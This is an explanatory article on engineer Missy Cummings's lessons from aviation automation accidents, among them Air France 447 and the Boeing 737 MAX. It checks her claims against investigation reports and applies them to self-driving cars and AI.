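# Missy Cummings on aviation automation accidents and their lessons for cars and AI

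## Cummings's Navy flying and the problem of mode confusion

Mary "Missy" Cummings is an American engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot who studies how people and automated machines work together. She directs the autonomy and robotics center at George Mason University in Virginia. For more than a decade she has argued that companies building self-driving cars, and lately other kinds of artificial intelligence, are repeating mistakes that aircraft designers made when they first put computers between pilots and their planes. Most of her evidence comes from accidents. Some happened around her in the Navy in the 1990s, and others are well-known airline disasters, such as the loss of Air France 447 over the Atlantic in 2009 and the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX.

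Cummings was a naval officer and pilot from 1988 to 1999, according to her George Mason University biography. She qualified to land the A-4, a light attack jet designed in the 1950s, on an aircraft carrier in June 1990, according to Monash University. She then joined a squadron in the Philippines that played the enemy in training fights. After the United States opened combat flying to women in 1993, she moved to the F-18, a much newer fighter, and flew it for about three years. She finished a doctorate in systems engineering at the University of Virginia in 2004 and taught at MIT and then at Duke University. Before her present post, she was also senior safety adviser to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

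### From the A-4 to the F-18

The change of aircraft matters to her argument because the two jets' controls work differently. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), Cummings recalled that in the A-4 she directly controlled the ailerons, the hinged wing panels that roll the aircraft, and the rudder, the tail-fin panel that swings the nose left or right. In the F-18, she moved the stick, and a computer determined the position of those surfaces.

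Doyle (2006), in *Retrofit Reconfigurable Flight Control System and the F/A-18C*, outlines how flight controls developed into fly-by-wire. Early pilots pulled on cables and rods that ran to the control surfaces. Jets flew too fast for muscle alone, so engineers added hydraulic power but kept the mechanical link from stick to surface. The A-4 belongs to this middle generation, so Cummings's "direct" is a slight simplification. Fly-by-wire came next, with a computer that reads the pilot's stick inputs and moves the control surfaces. NASA flew the first digital version on May 25, 1972, in a converted F-8 Crusader fighter.

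An autopilot flies to targets the pilot has chosen, such as a height or a heading, and the pilot can switch it off and fly by hand, whereas in a fly-by-wire aircraft the computer is at work even when the pilot flies by hand. Both are automation as Cummings defined it in a 2021 podcast with the Carnegie Council, because they follow clearly defined rules, as a thermostat does. She reserves "autonomy" for machines that have to estimate and guess, but admits that there is no crisp boundary between automation and autonomy.

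Both also have modes, which are states that determine what an automated system controls and how it responds to its operator. An autopilot may hold the aircraft level in one mode and make it descend in another. For the F-18's flight controls, Doyle lists the normal control augmentation system, as well as a direct electrical link and a mechanical link that serve as fallbacks when parts of the normal system fail. The pilot uses the same stick in each mode, but the aircraft handles differently.

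Mode confusion means acting on the belief that an automated system is in one mode when it is in another. The 1972 crash of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 is a clear example. Cummings recounted it in *Who Is in Charge?*, a 2014 article written with Jason Ryan, then a doctoral candidate at MIT. Cummings (2016), in *Hands Off*, attached the article to her testimony before a US Senate committee. A faulty indicator light distracted the crew on final approach. While they worked on it, the autopilot disengaged by accident without an alert, and the aircraft sank steadily into the Everglades. Apart from the light, the problem was the difference between what the autopilot was doing and what the crew thought it was doing. Investigators commonly classify such crashes as human error. Cummings and Ryan wanted a separate category, human–automation interaction failure, for accidents caused by how person and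 machine worked together and not by either alone.

### The touch-and-go accident

Cummings knew one such death firsthand and described it in a 2021 McKinsey Global Institute interview, *From fighter pilot to robotics pioneer*. F-18 pilots were flying touch-and-goes, in which the pilot lands, keeps rolling, adds power and takes off again. One of her peers had just made a touch-and-go that looked normal when he heard a warning tone, which she gives as "deedle deedle." The tone meant that the flight-control system had found an error in one of its axes, the directions in which an aircraft can turn.

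The Navy had trained its pilots, "pretty much like monkeys," as she put it, to press a reset button when they heard that tone. The button restarts the flight-control software, like switching a computer off and on very fast. This time the software restarted but did not reconnect properly with the hardware. It registered the rudder as centered, at zero, when the rudder was actually outside its limits. The aircraft flipped over, and the pilot died with no chance to escape.

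He could have worked out the mismatch from one page of the cockpit displays, but it was several menu layers down. He was alone in the aircraft, close to the ground, and had no time to look for it. Cummings said the accident report attributed the crash to pilot error.

Cummings allowed that the pilot could perhaps have found the fault, but she still objected to that verdict because "he was set up to fail." Long before the flight, other people had decided to use one tone and one button for this class of error, and had chosen where in the menus to put the page that mattered. If the next pilot gets the same tone, the same drill and the same buried page, a finding of pilot error gives the Navy nothing to fix except the pilots, which is the practical reason she wants investigators to look at design.

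Cummings calls the accident a case of mode confusion because the pilot thought the aircraft was in a safe mode when it was in a failed one. It fits the definition, though less neatly than Flight 401, where the Eastern crew misread an aircraft that was mostly working. In the F-18, by her account, the software and the rudder were out of sync, and the pilot's training had led him to his false belief. Even a pilot who understood the situation perfectly might not have saved the aircraft at that height. For these reasons, the accident is better evidence of bad design than of mode confusion.

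It also rests on her memory. One recorded crash resembles it. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident McDonnell Douglas F/A-18D Hornet 163445, Wednesday 30 August 1995*, a Navy F-18 crashed at Whitehouse Field in Florida during carrier-landing practice, killing the only person aboard, after one rudder stopped working on final approach. The date fits her time on the aircraft. But the entry, which a user contributed and the site does not vouch for, also describes the right engine losing power without warning. The landing officer waved the pilot off, he applied full throttle, and thrust from the one good engine yawed and rolled the jet toward the failed one. The entry doesn't mention a reset or a menu.

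Nobody has confirmed that the two accounts describe the same accident. If they do, the software fault was only part of the cause, and perhaps the smaller part, although a pilot with one dead engine needs the rudder more than at almost any other time. The F-18's designers had considered a failed rudder. According to lecture slides on the aircraft's controls from MIT OpenCourseWare (2002), analysis and simulation had indicated no carrier-landing problems with one rudder inoperative. In the fail-safe state, the actuator acts as a damper. A rudder pushed past its limits while the computer treats it as centered is a different and worse failure, and so is a lost rudder combined with a lost engine.

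Doyle later took part in Navy tests of software designed to reduce the demands on the pilot of a damaged F-18. The software compares how the aircraft is responding with how it should respond, and adjusts the pilot's commands to make up the difference. The improvement was modest in flight, within a limited test range, and substantial in simulations of more severe failures. The work shows that the pilot need not diagnose a control failure alone, but it dates from about a decade after Cummings flew the aircraft, so it is not evidence that the Navy overlooked an available solution in the 1990s.

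### One death a month

Cummings remembers the accident as one of many. She told McKinsey Global Institute that in her three or so years on fighters "on average one person died a month," all in training accidents and none in wartime. In 2026 she gave Physics Today the same figure and said that "it was all human–machine interaction problems." She had named the same cause in October 2021, when she told the Carnegie Council that the people she knew had died "all because of bad human-machine interaction."

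One death a month for three years comes to about 36. She has not said which group she is counting, and it could be F-18 crews, naval aviators generally or people she knew. Official figures can at least set an upper limit. They come from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, which tracks the military's most serious accidents, known as Class A mishaps. GAO's *Military Aircraft Safety* (1998) covers all the services, and Air & Space Forces Magazine took its Navy and Marine Corps numbers from the same study.

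| | 1975 | Mid-1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Class A mishaps, all services | 309 | 76 (1995) |
| Deaths, all services | 285 | 85 (1995) |
| Mishaps per 100,000 flying hours, all services | 4.3 | 1.5 (1995) |
| Class A mishaps, Navy and Marine Corps | 158 | 27 (1997) |
| Mishaps per 100,000 flying hours, Navy and Marine Corps | 7.3 | 1.9 (1997) |

GAO counted 85 deaths across all the services in fiscal 1995, 116 in 1996 and 76 in 1997, a total of 277. Cummings's 36 would be about 13 percent of them. That share is easy to believe for naval aviation as a whole, but it would be high for the F-18 alone, because the Navy and Marine Corps together had only 27 serious mishaps of every kind in 1997, and not every serious mishap kills someone. Her figure is plausible in scale, but these totals cannot confirm it.

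The word "all" is harder to defend. GAO's *Military Aircraft Safety* (1996) found that human error contributed to 73 percent of Class A mishaps in fiscal 1994 and 1995, which leaves about a quarter in which investigators reported none. Human error is also a wider category than trouble between pilot and computer. It includes misjudging a distance in close formation, which can happen in any aircraft. Cummings can fairly reply that investigators who overlook design, as she believes they did with her colleague, will also miscount its effects. That would justify reclassifying some accidents, perhaps many, but not all of them. Nobody has published a case-by-case review of the deaths she has in mind.

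Service safety officials told GAO that they had not identified the pace of operations or shortages of spare parts as a contributing cause in any recent Class A flight mishap. This counts against those two explanations but doesn't show that automation contributed to the mishaps.

### The accident record

Cummings links these deaths to a wider pattern. She told Physics Today that flying had been getting safer for years until a "little bump of accidents in the '80s and '90s," while she was in the military, and that those accidents sent her back to school. Earlier accounts give her reasons differently. Campus Times' *Cummings speaks about life as U.S. Navy pilot* (2002), a student reporter's summary of a talk, attributes her resignation to being shut out by her squadron and does not mention the accidents. By 2021 she was giving both reasons, and both may well be true.

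The bump does appear on a graph that Physics Today printed from the records of the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. The graph shows short-term rises in the 1980s and 1990s within an average decline since the 1970s. It counts accidents per year, worldwide, among commercial, military and private aircraft certified to carry six or more people, without adjusting for the number of flights. Air traffic grew a great deal over those two decades, so the yearly count could have risen while the risk on any one flight fell.

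The graph also doesn't sort accidents by cause, or separate aircraft full of software from the many older ones still flying. Cummings mentions airliners that flew into mountainsides or hit other aircraft, and automation did play a part in some accidents of the period, but crews had been flying sound aircraft into mountains since long before cockpits had computers. Tying the bump to automation would require comparing accident rates per flight for automated and older types in the same years, and then reading the investigations. But the accident rate across the military services fell by roughly two thirds between 1975 and 1995, as fly-by-wire fighters such as the F-16 and F-18 entered service. That decline doesn't prove the new controls made flying safer, either. GAO warned that serious mishaps were too rare to draw firm correlations between their causes and the overall rate.

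Cummings has credited automation with much of the long-term fall in the accident rate of commercial jets. In their 2014 article, Cummings and Ryan put the rate at about 4 per million departures in the mid-1970s, when automation began to spread through flight control and navigation, and at 1.4 in the most recent figures, from a Boeing summary running to 2012. They called automation "key" to the fall but offered no breakdown of its contribution, and much else changed over those years, from engines to the way airlines train crews. She criticizes automation for the accidents it introduced or made worse, even though, on her own reading, it prevented a larger number of others.

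More recent military figures run against the long-term trend. Using internal Pentagon data, Toropin and Kessler reported for the Associated Press, in *Recent data shows significant spike in US military aircraft accidents*, that the rate of severe accidents per 100,000 flight hours was 55 percent higher in the 2024 budget year than four years earlier. The Marine Corps rate nearly tripled. Accident rates change for many reasons, and this rise came long after fly-by-wire became common. The case for mode confusion therefore has to rest on step-by-step analysis of individual accidents, checked against flight recorder data.

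## Air France 447 and the limits of human back-up

Air France 447, an Airbus A330 with 228 people aboard, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of May 31, 2009, and fell into the Atlantic less than four hours later. Searchers found the wreckage in April 2011, at a depth of 3,900 meters, and raised both flight recorders the following month. BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, had the recorders' data for its final report, published in July 2012. The airliner had lost reliable airspeed readings for about a minute, during which the crew flew it into a stall that they never recognized.

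### From iced sensors to a stall

Pitot probes, small tubes that face the oncoming air, measure an aircraft's speed. Ice crystals probably blocked the A330's probes as the plane cruised at 35,000 feet at night, near the top of a cloud layer. The captain had left to rest about ten minutes earlier. A 32-year-old copilot was flying from the right seat while a more experienced copilot monitored from the left.

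At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control, and the pilot flying said "I have the controls." The fly-by-wire system also changed from its normal control law to an alternate one. A control law is a kind of mode that determines how the computer turns stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. The computer prevents the pilot from stalling the aircraft in normal law, but not in the alternate law that now applied. A stall is a loss of lift that occurs when the angle at which the wing meets the air, known as the angle of attack, is too steep. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose.

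The aircraft began to roll right. The flying pilot corrected with large sideways movements of the stick and also pulled back, raising the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The A330 climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed. A stall warning sounded briefly. The monitoring pilot noticed the climb and asked his colleague several times to descend. The flying pilot lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. About half a minute after the autopilot disconnected, the left-hand speed display was correct again.

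At 2:10:51 the stall warning sounded again, this time for 54 seconds. The pilot applied full thrust and kept pulling back. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall. When the captain came back, about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was dropping at roughly 10,000 feet per minute with an angle of attack above 40 degrees.

Then the warning stopped, although the stall continued. By design, the system rejects angle-of-attack readings when the measured speed is below 60 knots, and it can't give a warning without a reading. When the pilot pushed the nose down, which was the correct response, the measured speeds became valid and the warning sounded again. None of the three pilots identified the stall. The recording ended at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot had disconnected.

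### Cummings's two accounts

Cummings gave conflicting descriptions of the crash in two 2014 articles. In "Who Is in Charge?", she and Ryan wrote that a clogged sensor caused the autopilot to act as if the aircraft were too low and put it into an ever steeper climb while the pilot was distracted. When the stall warning sounded, he did not understand what was happening and tried to climb even more steeply.

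The last part is close to what happened, but the autopilot did not cause the climb. It had disconnected before the pilot pulled back, and BEA found that the control surfaces followed the pilots' inputs throughout the flight. The low altitude has some basis in fact. When the airspeed readings failed, the altitude shown on the right-hand display also dropped by about 330 feet, and BEA thought the pilot may have pulled up partly to regain it. If so, the pilot's reaction to a false reading contributed to the climb.

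The correct sequence of events was public when Cummings and Ryan wrote their article. They already blamed the autopilot in a 2013 draft, *Shared Authority Concerns in Automated Driving Applications*. The draft's only reference for its list of accidents is a book from 2007, two years before the crash, and neither version cites the BEA report. The published article still had the error when Cummings submitted it to the Senate in 2016. Shift Magazine, a car industry trade magazine, printed much the same account in 2021 and quoted Cummings in the wording of the 2013 draft.

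Her other article, *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014), is closer to the investigation's findings. She wrote that icing gave the pilots erroneous information, and that they couldn't cope with the uncertainty because they had not gained the necessary knowledge or expertise. She does not describe an autopilot climb in this version. But she also wrote that the plane crashed "because of pilot error," a label she and Ryan wanted to replace that same year and one she rejects for her colleague in the F-18.

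### Which lessons survive

Cummings and Ryan blamed the displays as well as the automation, and BEA's findings support them on the displays. The computers detected that the speed readings disagreed but showed the crew no message about it. The message screen gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could lead pilots to fear flying too fast when the danger was flying too slowly. The cockpit had no display of the angle of attack. Another alert was sounding for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning, and BEA could not rule out that the crew failed to pick out the stall warning from the noise.

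Cummings and Ryan treated Air France 447 as a case of pilots lacking the information they needed, while Shift Magazine linked the crash to mode confusion. BEA's evidence suggests two possible instances of mode confusion, both with the autopilot off. In one, the monitoring pilot read out the change to alternate law, but his colleague may not have grasped that the aircraft could now stall.

The second involves the flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show the pilot how to steer. Before the failure, it had been set to hold the cruising height. The bars disappeared, then returned in a mode for climbing or descending at a set rate, with a target of 1,400 feet per minute upward. Neither pilot called out the new mode. BEA thought the pilot probably followed the bars, perhaps believing they would keep him at cruising height. That would be a textbook case of mode confusion, but it is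 an inference from his stick movements, because he never said what he was trying to do.

Inattention does not explain the crash well. In the minutes before the failure, the copilots discussed the turbulence ahead, turned 12 degrees left, adjusted the weather radar, slowed down and switched on the engine de-icing. BEA noted that concentration is lower in cruise, which made the surprise worse, but the crew noticed the autopilot disconnection at once and took over.

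Cummings has better examples of inattention. On Eastern 401, the crew did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged. On Northwest 188, in the fall of 2009, the autopilot worked normally and the pilots got bored. As Cummings and Ryan tell it, they became absorbed in conversation, opened their laptops, misdialed a radio frequency and missed at least one text message from air traffic control. When a flight attendant asked about the landing time, they discovered that they had flown more than 100 miles past Minneapolis. They landed safely an hour late.

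After the failure, the Air France crew did come to resemble the Eastern crew. The monitoring pilot turned to the fault messages and for some seconds was unaware of the climb.

### Startle, training and the wider system

The BEA put more weight on startle than Cummings did. It considered surprise a normal reaction for any crew in the first seconds, and thought shock and a lack of practice explained the first sharp pull on the stick. It found the continued pulling much harder to explain. Possible reasons include the pilot's fixation on keeping the wings level and his wish to climb, which he had expressed before the failure. He may also have believed the aircraft was going too fast, since he later said "I have the impression we have speed" and reduced the thrust to idle.

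Training is the other main explanation. Neither copilot had practiced flying by hand at high altitude, or the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. Both had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed in roughly the previous six months, but it included none of the fault messages that filled the screen during the accident.

BEA's evidence about other crews makes it hard to attribute the accident to two unusually weak pilots. BEA studied earlier cases in which aircraft lost airspeed readings in cruise. The crews never applied the emergency maneuver, and almost all who heard a stall warning thought it surprising and irrelevant. But those crews survived, so something more went wrong on Flight 447. Probe icing was also a known problem. Air France had modified the probes on the first of its aircraft on May 30, one day before the flight, and the European regulator had decided not to make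 the change compulsory.

In May 2026 a French appeals court found Airbus and Air France guilty of corporate manslaughter, overturning a lower court's 2023 acquittal, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). Both companies said they would appeal to France's highest court. Prosecutors had focused on poor training and a failure to follow up earlier sensor faults.

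BEA's explanations include the training, the displays and the failure of everyone involved to learn from earlier incidents, so Insurance Journal overdraws the contrast between the court's wide view of the causes and a crash report focused mainly on the pilots. BEA's broader criticism was that the safety system relied on a surprised crew to steady the aircraft and then quickly find the right procedure. When the crew failed to steady the aircraft, they lost the means to find the procedure. This is close to what Cummings and Ryan meant by a human–automation interaction failure, so their category fits the crash even though their account of it was wrong.

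### Skill, rules, knowledge and expertise

If people make poor back-ups, designers need a way to decide which jobs to leave to them. Cummings proposes SRKE, a scale that ranks tasks by the reasoning and uncertainty they involve. Its four levels are skill, rule, knowledge and expertise, with no sharp boundaries between them. She took the first three from a 1983 paper by Jens Rasmussen and added expertise and the link to uncertainty.

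| Level | Flying example | Role for the computer |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Scanning the instruments and correcting any drift from the intended course, height or speed | Best candidate for automation, if the sensors are reliable |
| Rule | Seeing an engine light, finding the right procedure in the manual and following it | Possible candidate, if the rules are well established and tested |
| Knowledge | Deciding whether to land on water or try for an airport after losing the engines | Organizing and filtering data for the pilot |
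| Expertise | Judging a new situation after handling many failures in different conditions | Helping a person whose reasoning is better |

Cummings would give skill-based flying to computers because people do it worse. They struggle to sustain focused attention for more than 20 to 30 minutes, they get tired, and they need about half a second to respond to what they see. A computer with good sensors can hold an aircraft steady for hours and correct errors almost immediately. The upper levels call for judgment in situations that nobody programmed for, and she considered algorithms brittle because they fail in such situations.

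The condition about sensors matters because on Air France 447 the sensors failed, and control at the simplest level of flying returned to pilots who had not been doing it. Cummings attributes the crash to a lack of knowledge or expertise, and BEA agreed that a better understanding of high-altitude flight would have helped. But much of what the crew needed was lower on her scale. They had to keep the aircraft steady, which is a skill, and then recognize that a written procedure for unreliable airspeed applied. Both pilots remarked on the loss of speed readings, but neither called for the procedure. Cummings describes this difficulty at the rule level, where people fail because they cannot tell which rule fits. A clear message about the speed readings would have made the choice easier without requiring greater expertise.

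Her example of good cooperation is US Airways 1549, the Airbus A320 that landed on the Hudson River in 2009 after its engines failed. The captain quickly weighed the options and chose the river. By Cummings's account, the fly-by-wire system meanwhile trimmed the aircraft, calculated the best gliding speed and adjusted the pitch for landing, which pilots find difficult to maintain. She considers this mutual support critical to the outcome. Because the engine failure left the computer able to do its part, the case is good evidence for dividing the work when engines fail but weaker evidence for what to do when sensors fail.

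### Practice and skill loss

In their article on driverless cars, Cummings and Ryan describe a drawback of giving skill-based flying to the computer. When automation works well, operators rely on it and stop using their own skills. Those skills decline, so the operators rely on the automation even more, which Cummings and Ryan say can lead back to mode confusion. The argument is plausible, but the two studies they cite for it are about trust in automation and ways of dividing work between people and machines. Judging by their titles, neither seems to have tested how well airline pilots fly after months on autopilot.

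They also point to a 2013 safety alert from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which they paraphrase as recommending that pilots "fly more in manual mode than using the autopilot." The FAA more likely wanted pilots to fly by hand more often than they had been, since the literal reading would have crews flying most of an ocean crossing by hand.

In her 2021 interview with McKinsey Global Institute, Cummings said that most pilots touch the stick for about three and a half minutes per flight on an Airbus and seven on a Boeing. She gave no source, but the New York Times also reported the Boeing figure and said Airbus pilots spent even less time at the controls. The airline pilot Patrick Smith, in Ask the Pilot's *We are told that planes basically fly themselves. How true is this?*, treats such numbers as part of a myth that pilots merely "babysit the autopilot." Cummings called pilots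 "babysitters" in the interview. *Despite Consumer Worries, the Future of Aviation Will Be More Automated* (Rice and Winter, 2019) puts manual flying on larger aircraft at three to six minutes per flight, which is close to her numbers.

Smith mostly objects to the conclusion people draw. A pilot who is not holding the stick may still be choosing the route, programming the autopilot and watching the weather. The minutes measure practice at handling the aircraft, which is what matters for skill loss.

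Airliners can land themselves, and Cummings has written that they have done so for years, more smoothly than people do. But Smith told National Geographic (2013) that pilots perform more than 99 percent of landings by hand, and that he sees only a few automatic ones a year, in very poor visibility. If pilots hand-fly for only a few minutes per flight and land the aircraft themselves, they get most of their hand-flying practice close to the ground. Air France 447 needed hand-flying at 35,000 feet, where the aircraft handles differently.

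The pilot flying that night had logged 368 hours in the previous six months, with 18 takeoffs and 16 landings. If he flew manually for three and a half minutes per flight, an unsourced average, he would have had about an hour of manual flying in that time. This is a rough estimate, but it shows how little practice a busy long-haul pilot may get.

Even so, the crash is weak evidence for skill loss in the strict sense, because BEA found no training in manual flying at high altitude, and pilots cannot lose a skill they never had. Stall recovery is different because pilots learn its principles in their first hours of training. But they may meet an approach to a stall only a few times in a career, and BEA doubted that airline training built or maintained the skill. More hand-flying on ordinary flights would do little for either problem, but simulator sessions with realistic failures at cruising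 altitude might help with both.

Pilots' own reports also can't settle which skills decline. IATA's *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills Report*, a survey by the airlines' trade association, asked pilots about their recent manual flying and when they would avoid it. The answers can show how much practice pilots get. To measure how that practice affects each skill, researchers would have to put pilots with different amounts of recent practice through the same failures in a simulator and score their handling separately from their diagnosis.

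### Aircraft without pilots

Cummings told McKinsey Global Institute that the aircraft of package carriers such as FedEx, UPS and DHL "could and should become drone aircraft." She expected passenger flights to keep at least one captain for her lifetime, less because of the science of flying than because of "shared fate," the comfort passengers take from knowing that someone in the cockpit is trying to save their own life too. She has also studied single-pilot flight, the intermediate step. Cummings, Stimpson and Clamann (2016), in *Functional requirements for onboard intelligent automation in single pilot operations*, interviewed experienced airline pilots to establish what a system would have to do to replace the copilot.

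A pilotless freighter would have no startled, unpracticed crew to hand control to, so its software would have to deal with iced probes itself. That may be feasible, since the A330's computers did detect that the airspeed readings disagreed, and the response was a written procedure for pitch and thrust. Failures that no procedure covers are harder and, on Cummings's scale, still need a person. For a drone, that person would be on the ground, with even less feel for what the aircraft is doing.

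## The Boeing 737 MAX and immature software

Cummings uses the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning about software that goes into service before it is ready. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. All 346 people aboard the two aircraft died. On both MAX airliners, false sensor readings made the automation push the nose down while the pilots were flying by hand, whereas on Air France 447 false readings had made the automation disconnect.

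### One sensor and a repeating command

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing had to mount them higher and further forward. In some conditions, high engine power could then pitch the nose up. *Cockpit Automation, Flight Systems Complexity, and Aircraft Certification* (2019), a Congressional Research Service report, explains that Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail whose angle tips the aircraft nose-up or nose-down. Pilots call this adjustment trim.

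The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, described MCAS's logic to the Senate Commerce Committee. MCAS acted only in manual flight with the wing flaps retracted, when the measured angle of attack passed a threshold that depended on speed. Pilots could stop or reverse its nose-down trim with their trim switches. But if the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS trimmed the nose down again, and could repeat the cycle for as long as the reading stayed high. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one, so a single bad sensor could start the cycle.

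The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the fullest official account of the program. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation. The day before the Lion Air crash, a mechanic fitted a refurbished sensor to the aircraft. It gave false readings on the next flight, and MCAS activated. An off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat recognized the problem and told the crew to use two cutout switches, which removed electrical power from the trim, and they landed safely. The captain logged several warnings but not the use of the switches, so the next crew didn't know the switches had been used, and they had no third pilot to help them. MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down more than 20 times before they lost control.

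Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed. Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered US operators to respond to such false readings with the procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which uses the same cutout switches. The system was public by the time the Ethiopian crew flew. Right after takeoff, their left sensor showed the nose about 75 degrees up, while the right one showed a few degrees, which is normal in a climb. MCAS activated four times.

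In the opinion article *The Boeing 737 MAX Crisis* (INFORMS, 2019), Arnold Barnett wrote that the Ethiopian pilots turned MCAS off but could not stop the descent. In apparent desperation, they restored the power, which restarted MCAS. Critics said they should have slowed down, but Barnett reported that other pilots thought this would have been very dangerous. He did not try to settle the dispute.

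### Why the crews did not start the checklist

Boeing expected pilots to treat an MCAS failure as an ordinary trim failure and run the runaway-stabilizer checklist, whose first five steps they know by heart. Federal guidelines were based on the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds. In a simulator, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and counter an unwanted MCAS activation, and found the result "catastrophic." Boeing did not share that result with the FAA or the airlines, and the rules did not require it to do so.

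Van Paassen, Reitsma and colleagues, in *The Skill Assumption* (2021), think the pilots probably knew the steps but lacked the cue to start them. The checklist applies when uncommanded trim moves "continuously." In older failures, a stuck switch kept the trim running in the direction the pilot had chosen, but MCAS moved it in bursts, against the pilot's commands. Another system, Speed Trim, also commonly produces bursts of automatic trim on every 737 in normal manual flight.

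The pilots also had to deal with distractions. The same bad sensor made the two pilots' speed and altitude displays disagree, shook the captain's control column and set off low-speed warnings even though the Lion Air jet was flying fast. The Lion Air crew was also talking to air traffic control and looking for a place to fly a holding pattern.

Van Paassen and colleagues base their explanation on Rasmussen's levels, the first three of SRKE. Running a memorized checklist is rule-based, but recognizing when to start it is a skill that pilots acquire only by encountering the pattern in realistic training. Before the first crash, MAX pilots had learned about the new aircraft on a tablet. Without a familiar pattern, they had to work out the problem from first principles, which is slow. The off-duty pilot on the earlier flight may have worked it out because he was not busy flying.

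This analysis draws on accident records, not an experiment. It fits the Lion Air crash better than the Ethiopian one, because the Ethiopian pilots did reach the cutout switches, according to Barnett. The NTSB came to a compatible view from its part in both investigations. Its chairman said the crews faced several alarms at once and did not react as Boeing and the FAA had assumed.

### Was it mode confusion?

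Within days of the second crash, before investigators had read the flight recorders, Mark Rosekind said the crash sounded like "mode confusion." Rosekind, a former head of NHTSA, was then working for the self-driving company Zoox. Axios' *Too much computer* quoted him describing a pilot who does not understand the machine and is "literally battling the computer in the cockpit."

The Lion Air pilots did fight the automation, but the label "mode confusion" fits poorly because they could not misjudge the mode of a system they had never heard of. One could say that they wrongly believed they were in plain manual flight, but a definition that broad would cover almost any surprise from automation.

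Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777 that hit a seawall at San Francisco in 2013, is a much clearer case. Its pilots knew about the autothrottle, which controls engine power, but they had unintentionally put it into a state where it no longer held their speed. They apparently did not realize this as the aircraft slowed.

The distinction affects the remedy. Clearer displays and better training can reduce mode confusion. A light showing that MCAS was active, an idea Boeing rejected, might have helped the Lion Air crew, but it would not have corrected the sensor or stopped MCAS's repeated commands. Cummings and Ryan's broader category, human–automation interaction failure, fits the crashes better, as long as it doesn't imply equal fault.

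Cummings does not use the term "mode confusion" for the MAX in her 2021 paper. When she explained the concept to McKinsey Global Institute that year, her examples were the F-18 accident and drivers who trust driver assistance too much.

### A mature aircraft with new software

In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, Cummings (2021) judged the MAX by technology readiness level (TRL). NASA proposed the TRL scale in the 1970s with seven steps and later extended it to nine.

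| TRL | What engineers have done |
|---|---|
| 1 | Observed the basic principles |
| 2 | Formulated a concept or application |
| 3 | Shown by analysis and experiment that the critical function can work |
| 4 | Tested components in a laboratory |
| 5 | Tested components in a relevant environment |
| 6 | Demonstrated a model or prototype in a relevant environment |
| 7 | Demonstrated a prototype in the environment where it will operate |
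| 8 | Completed the actual system and qualified it through tests |
| 9 | Proved the actual system in operation |

Versions of the 737 had been flying for more than fifty years, so the airframe was at technology readiness level (TRL) 9. Cummings wrote that this history led to a "cavalier assumption" that the new code did not need to be treated as a new component. She put the MAX's control software "probably" at TRL 5 to 6. She argued that the whole aircraft was no more mature than this software, because flight depended on it.

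She gave no evidence for the number. She also pointed out that none of the nine definitions contains the word "software", which makes it hard to place code on the scale. Taken literally, the definitions would put MCAS much higher, because the FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017 and airlines had flown it for 17 months before the first crash. Her estimate makes more sense as a judgment about the quality of the testing.

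The paper's distinction between TRL 6 and TRL 7 is more useful for that judgment. Cummings considers the step between them easy to overlook because it depends on the difference between a relevant environment and a realistic one. For MCAS, a realistic test would have included a failed sensor, several simultaneous alarms and ordinary airline pilots who had not heard of the system.

The main fault in MCAS was its design. Cummings also calls the code "untested," which doesn't describe this fault. The software did what it was programmed to do, but Boeing had chosen to rely on one sensor, to let the command repeat and to count on a quick response from the crew. The code would have passed tests that checked only whether it followed its specification.

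Boeing also had a financial reason to make its new software look mature. It was competing with the Airbus A320neo, and *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) points out that presenting the MAX as a version of the existing 737 spared airlines costly simulator training. A 2013 email obtained by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure records a plan to describe MCAS as part of the speed trim function to avoid greater certification and training requirements. A readiness scale offers little protection when a company scores its own software and benefits from a high score.

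### Brittleness and top-down reasoning

Cummings discusses the MAX in one paragraph of a paper mainly about machine learning. She calls an algorithm brittle when it cannot adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. A vision system learns to label a tiger by finding mathematical patterns in the edges and lines of tens of thousands of similar images, and a small change can keep an image from matching those patterns. In one experiment she cites, four black and white stickers on a stop sign led an algorithm to classify it as a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit sign.

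She attributes this to machine learning doing only bottom-up reasoning, which builds a picture of the world from what the senses take in. Cummings argued that this suits it to the skill end of SRKE, but that it lacks top-down reasoning, which uses expectation and experience to fill the gaps. Drivers reason top-down when they infer where a lane line continues under snow, or when they see part of a stop sign behind a branch and know to stop.

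Her most concrete example is a 2017 collision in Las Vegas between a driverless shuttle and a truck. The truck driver backed up slowly to get more room and expected the shuttle to back up too, as a human driver would have. The shuttle had no rule for the situation and could not drive in reverse.

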